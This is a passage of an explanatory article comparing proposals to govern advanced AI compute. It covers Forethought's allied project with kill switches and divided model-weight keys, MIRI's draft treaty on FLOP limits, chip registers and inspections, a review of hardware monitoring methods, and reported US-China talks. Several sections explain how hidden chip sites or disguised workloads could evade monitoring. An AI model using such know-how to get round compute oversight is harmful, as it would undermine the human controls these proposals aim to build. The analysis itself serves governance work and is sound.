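| 3 | 0.06% | 98.9% |
| 6 | 1 in 200 million | 55% |

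On these invented figures, a threshold of two or three is much better than either extreme. Requiring six, the number Forethought proposes for major decisions, would leave the allies with little more than an even chance of stopping a seizure.

A switch must also still work when the allies need it. The machines would be in American buildings, so American staff could disconnect a switch, or replace the part it controls, before their government announced anything. The allies' slower forms of pressure might be more dependable. The Netherlands, for instance, could stop supplying the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought lists this among the threats that might persuade the United States to accept a joint project, but concedes that many of them seem unlikely today.

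### Dividing the keys to a model

The founders would also each hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible". A standard method for dividing the key treats it as one point on a curve whose equation has six unknown numbers, and gives each founder a different point on that curve. Any six founders can work out the equation and recover the key, while five learn nothing about it. If four founders refuse or lose their parts, however, nobody can open the model.

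But dividing the key protects only the stored copy of the weights. American machines would hold the weights in readable form while the model was serving users. Confidential computing could hide them from the operator's staff, but it would have to withstand attacks by a government that had the chips.

### Terms for those who stay outside

A country could be "in good standing" without joining. It would have to refrain from cyberattacks on members and get permission before training models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. In return, it could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and receive part of the reserved 10% of equity. Half of that equity would be divided equally among countries and half by population. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the country's sovereignty.

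If 190 countries qualified and the project paid out $100 billion in profit one year, a country with 1% of their combined population would receive

(5% ÷ 190 + 5% × 1%) × $100 billion ≈ $76 million

Such a country would have about 80 million people, so this is slightly less than a dollar per person. Trade is a much stronger incentive, because countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. Only members could buy the best chips. The draft treaty classes a decision on a country's standing as major, so at the start the United States might be able to make it alone.

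### An agreement between rivals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California draft an agreement for states that do not trust each other. They argue that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and that nobody should build it until researchers know how to control it. Experts disagree widely about the size of this danger. The MIRI researchers accept that there is no political will for their plan and that it would give up some of AI's benefits as well as the American lead.

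The agreement would divide training runs by size:

- below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban training, apart from agreed exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving cars

Grok 4's training run was 500 times the upper limit. Companies could keep running models they had already trained, so most current AI services would continue, but the largest new training runs would stop.

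At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council in charge, and each would have a veto. A French university that wanted to train a modest model with 10²³ FLOP would therefore need the consent of inspectors from both countries. The council could admit other powerful states later.

### Which chips states would declare

States would have to declare any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is what 16 H100s have in total. Chips count as a group if they are at the same site, share a fast network link or work on a job together. A single Nvidia 72-chip rack is well over the limit. All such groups would have to be in declared data centres that inspectors could reach, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport.

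Each state would give a new technical body a register of its chips, listing their locations, types, quantities, network links and any serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so that nobody could declare a chip broken and then repair it in secret.

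Private owners would keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and admit inspectors, while owners of fewer than about 1,000 H100 equivalents would generally have to move them to a monitored building and use them over the internet. Most customers of cloud companies already use chips remotely. Armies and intelligence agencies would find these arrangements harder to accept, so the draft allows more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues admit that other states might consider this unfair.

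### The argument over 16 chips

A reader of the proposal objected that the limit of 16 chips was too low. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,000 years

to complete a run the size of Grok 4's. The reader suggested allowing about 64 chips instead. Memory also supports the objection, since a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, more than 16 H100s can hold.

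Scher and colleagues base the limit on their own ban, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. With less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed, 16 chips would reach that total in two years. Someone evading the ban could also combine small groups. For example, 63 hidden sites with 16 H100s each, about 1,000 chips in total, could finish a banned run in 12 days if they worked together efficiently.

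Better algorithms could weaken any limit. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, six years of progress would shorten the 2,000-year run to less than three years (2,000 ÷ 3⁶). They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, which is probably harder to police than chips. They think a low limit would have little effect on ordinary users, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many.

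The dispute is about which training runs to ban. If states prohibited only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the same two-year test would let them leave groups of 1,600 H100s unmonitored. Inspectors would have far fewer sites to find, and most universities could keep their machines. States that want to prevent only the largest training runs could therefore accept a much higher limit.

### Deadlines from one day to two years

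Article V of the draft gives states 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, list and gather all the chips it covers. An appendix sets out a schedule that starts with the largest groups of chips, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

| Size in H100 equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
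| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For groups of 10,000 chips or fewer, each deadline is close to the time a group of that size needs for a banned run. A cheat who started on the first day would therefore have little time to finish before inspectors were due to find the chips. A site with 100,000 chips could finish a run within hours, so states would have to know about the site before the agreement began. Scher and colleagues expect that they would, because intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

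However, the appendix's schedule conflicts with Article V. A state that had not found a laboratory's 50 H100s on day 121 would have broken the article but still be on time under the appendix. Negotiators would have to choose between a deadline that most states would miss and one that left small groups of chips unmonitored for up to two years.

### Inspections that a suspect can veto

A state that suspected another of hiding a data centre could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared site. The suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and both states would have to approve the inspectors. Each country would receive at most 20 such visits a year.

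The council, however, would have only two members and decide by consensus. China and the United States could each refuse an inspection of their own sites, and there would be no outside majority to overrule them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the procedure, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on each side's spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. The other side would also learn something from a refusal, but could respond only with pressure. The draft starts with measures such as sanctions and allows cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort. A dispute over one locked building might become dangerous if neither government could show what was inside.

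A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. A government leaving in order to build advanced AI would have a strong reason to refuse. The draft mentions but does not adopt mutual kill switches, which would let each rival permanently shut down the other's clusters.

Nine allies could require agreement from some but not all members before shutting down machines, but two rivals could only let either act alone or require both to agree. If either could act alone, and each had a 2% yearly chance of doing so wrongly, at least one would wrongly lose its chips in about 4% of years. If both had to agree, a rival that cheated could block the shutdown of its own machines.

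### What monitors can prove today

Both plans assume that outsiders can learn what a chip is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control chips and rates how close each is to practical use. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, so secret or commercial projects may be further ahead.

| Question | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
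|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a large computing site? | Power and heat readings | Usable now | Climate modelling can look like AI training |
| Are the declared chips there? | Inspectors on site | Usable now | Needs many people |
| Where is a particular chip? | Timing its replies to known servers | Near-term | The owner can keep the chip offline |
| Is the chip training a model? | Software that recognises types of work | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Untested against deliberate disguise |
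| How much computing has it done? | A tamper-resistant counter on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Did the declared training run take place? | Replaying samples of it | Needs research | Misses work on undeclared chips |
| Do several governments approve the run? | Shared cryptographic control | Speculative | No prototype |

A chip's response time can help locate it because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

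Software correctly identified AI training 95% of the time in tests that covered ten model designs, but finding banned training runs is harder than that figure suggests. Suppose a site runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them banned training runs, and the software wrongly classifies 5% of both banned and permitted jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the banned runs but also raise about 500 false alarms. Inspectors would have to examine about 50 jobs for each violation they found, even if nobody was trying to fool them.

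Replaying parts of a training run would give much stronger evidence. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector could then repeat randomly chosen segments on trusted chips and check that the results matched. If 1% of the segments were false, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. Researchers have not yet made such methods secure and efficient enough for the largest runs.

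Ansari also puts hardware off-switches, which Forethought's plan might need, in the research category. One design would place thousands of small circuits on each chip and stop the chip when its signed permission expired. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, 0.5% of an H100's total. The main difficulty is protecting the circuits from an owner who can open the chip.

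The chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. Ansari argues that even a powerful state could not alter thousands of them one by one, though it might plant a flaw in all of them at the factory. The standard should therefore be similar to the one used in nuclear inspection, where tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

It is uncertain how soon chips with such protections could be in wide use. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread, which points to the early 2030s. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, and think states could retrofit existing chips in one or two years once the technology exists and the states know where the chips are. Both forecasts draw on the same 2024 study, so they aren't independent.

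An agreement that started now would therefore depend mainly on people, cameras, power meters and limits on network cables. Slow links would let a site serve users while making large training runs impractical. But developers are learning to train with less communication, and Ansari warns that this makes such limits less useful. Slow links also wouldn't stop a site from doing the inference part of reinforcement learning.

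Human inspection would also be expensive. Keeping two inspectors at a site around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or about ten people on 35-hour weeks. An agreement that covered 500 sites would need about 5,000 inspectors, before counting holidays and travel.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents. Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks that month, according to China Daily's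 *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

On 10 November, the week before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. Bessent did not say whether the channel for these alerts was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The reported subjects of his speech did not include chips or data centres.

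The dialogue is therefore a long way from common monitoring, but the channel resembles an early step in the MIRI researchers' plan. They suggest that the two governments first set up secure communications, then tell each other confidentially every year where their most important AI systems run and how large those data centres are. The governments would also announce very large training runs in advance. Neither would have to admit inspectors at that stage. Satellites already show the biggest sites, so exchanging lists would reveal little about those. Each side could also start checking the other's honesty by comparing the list it received with what it already knew.
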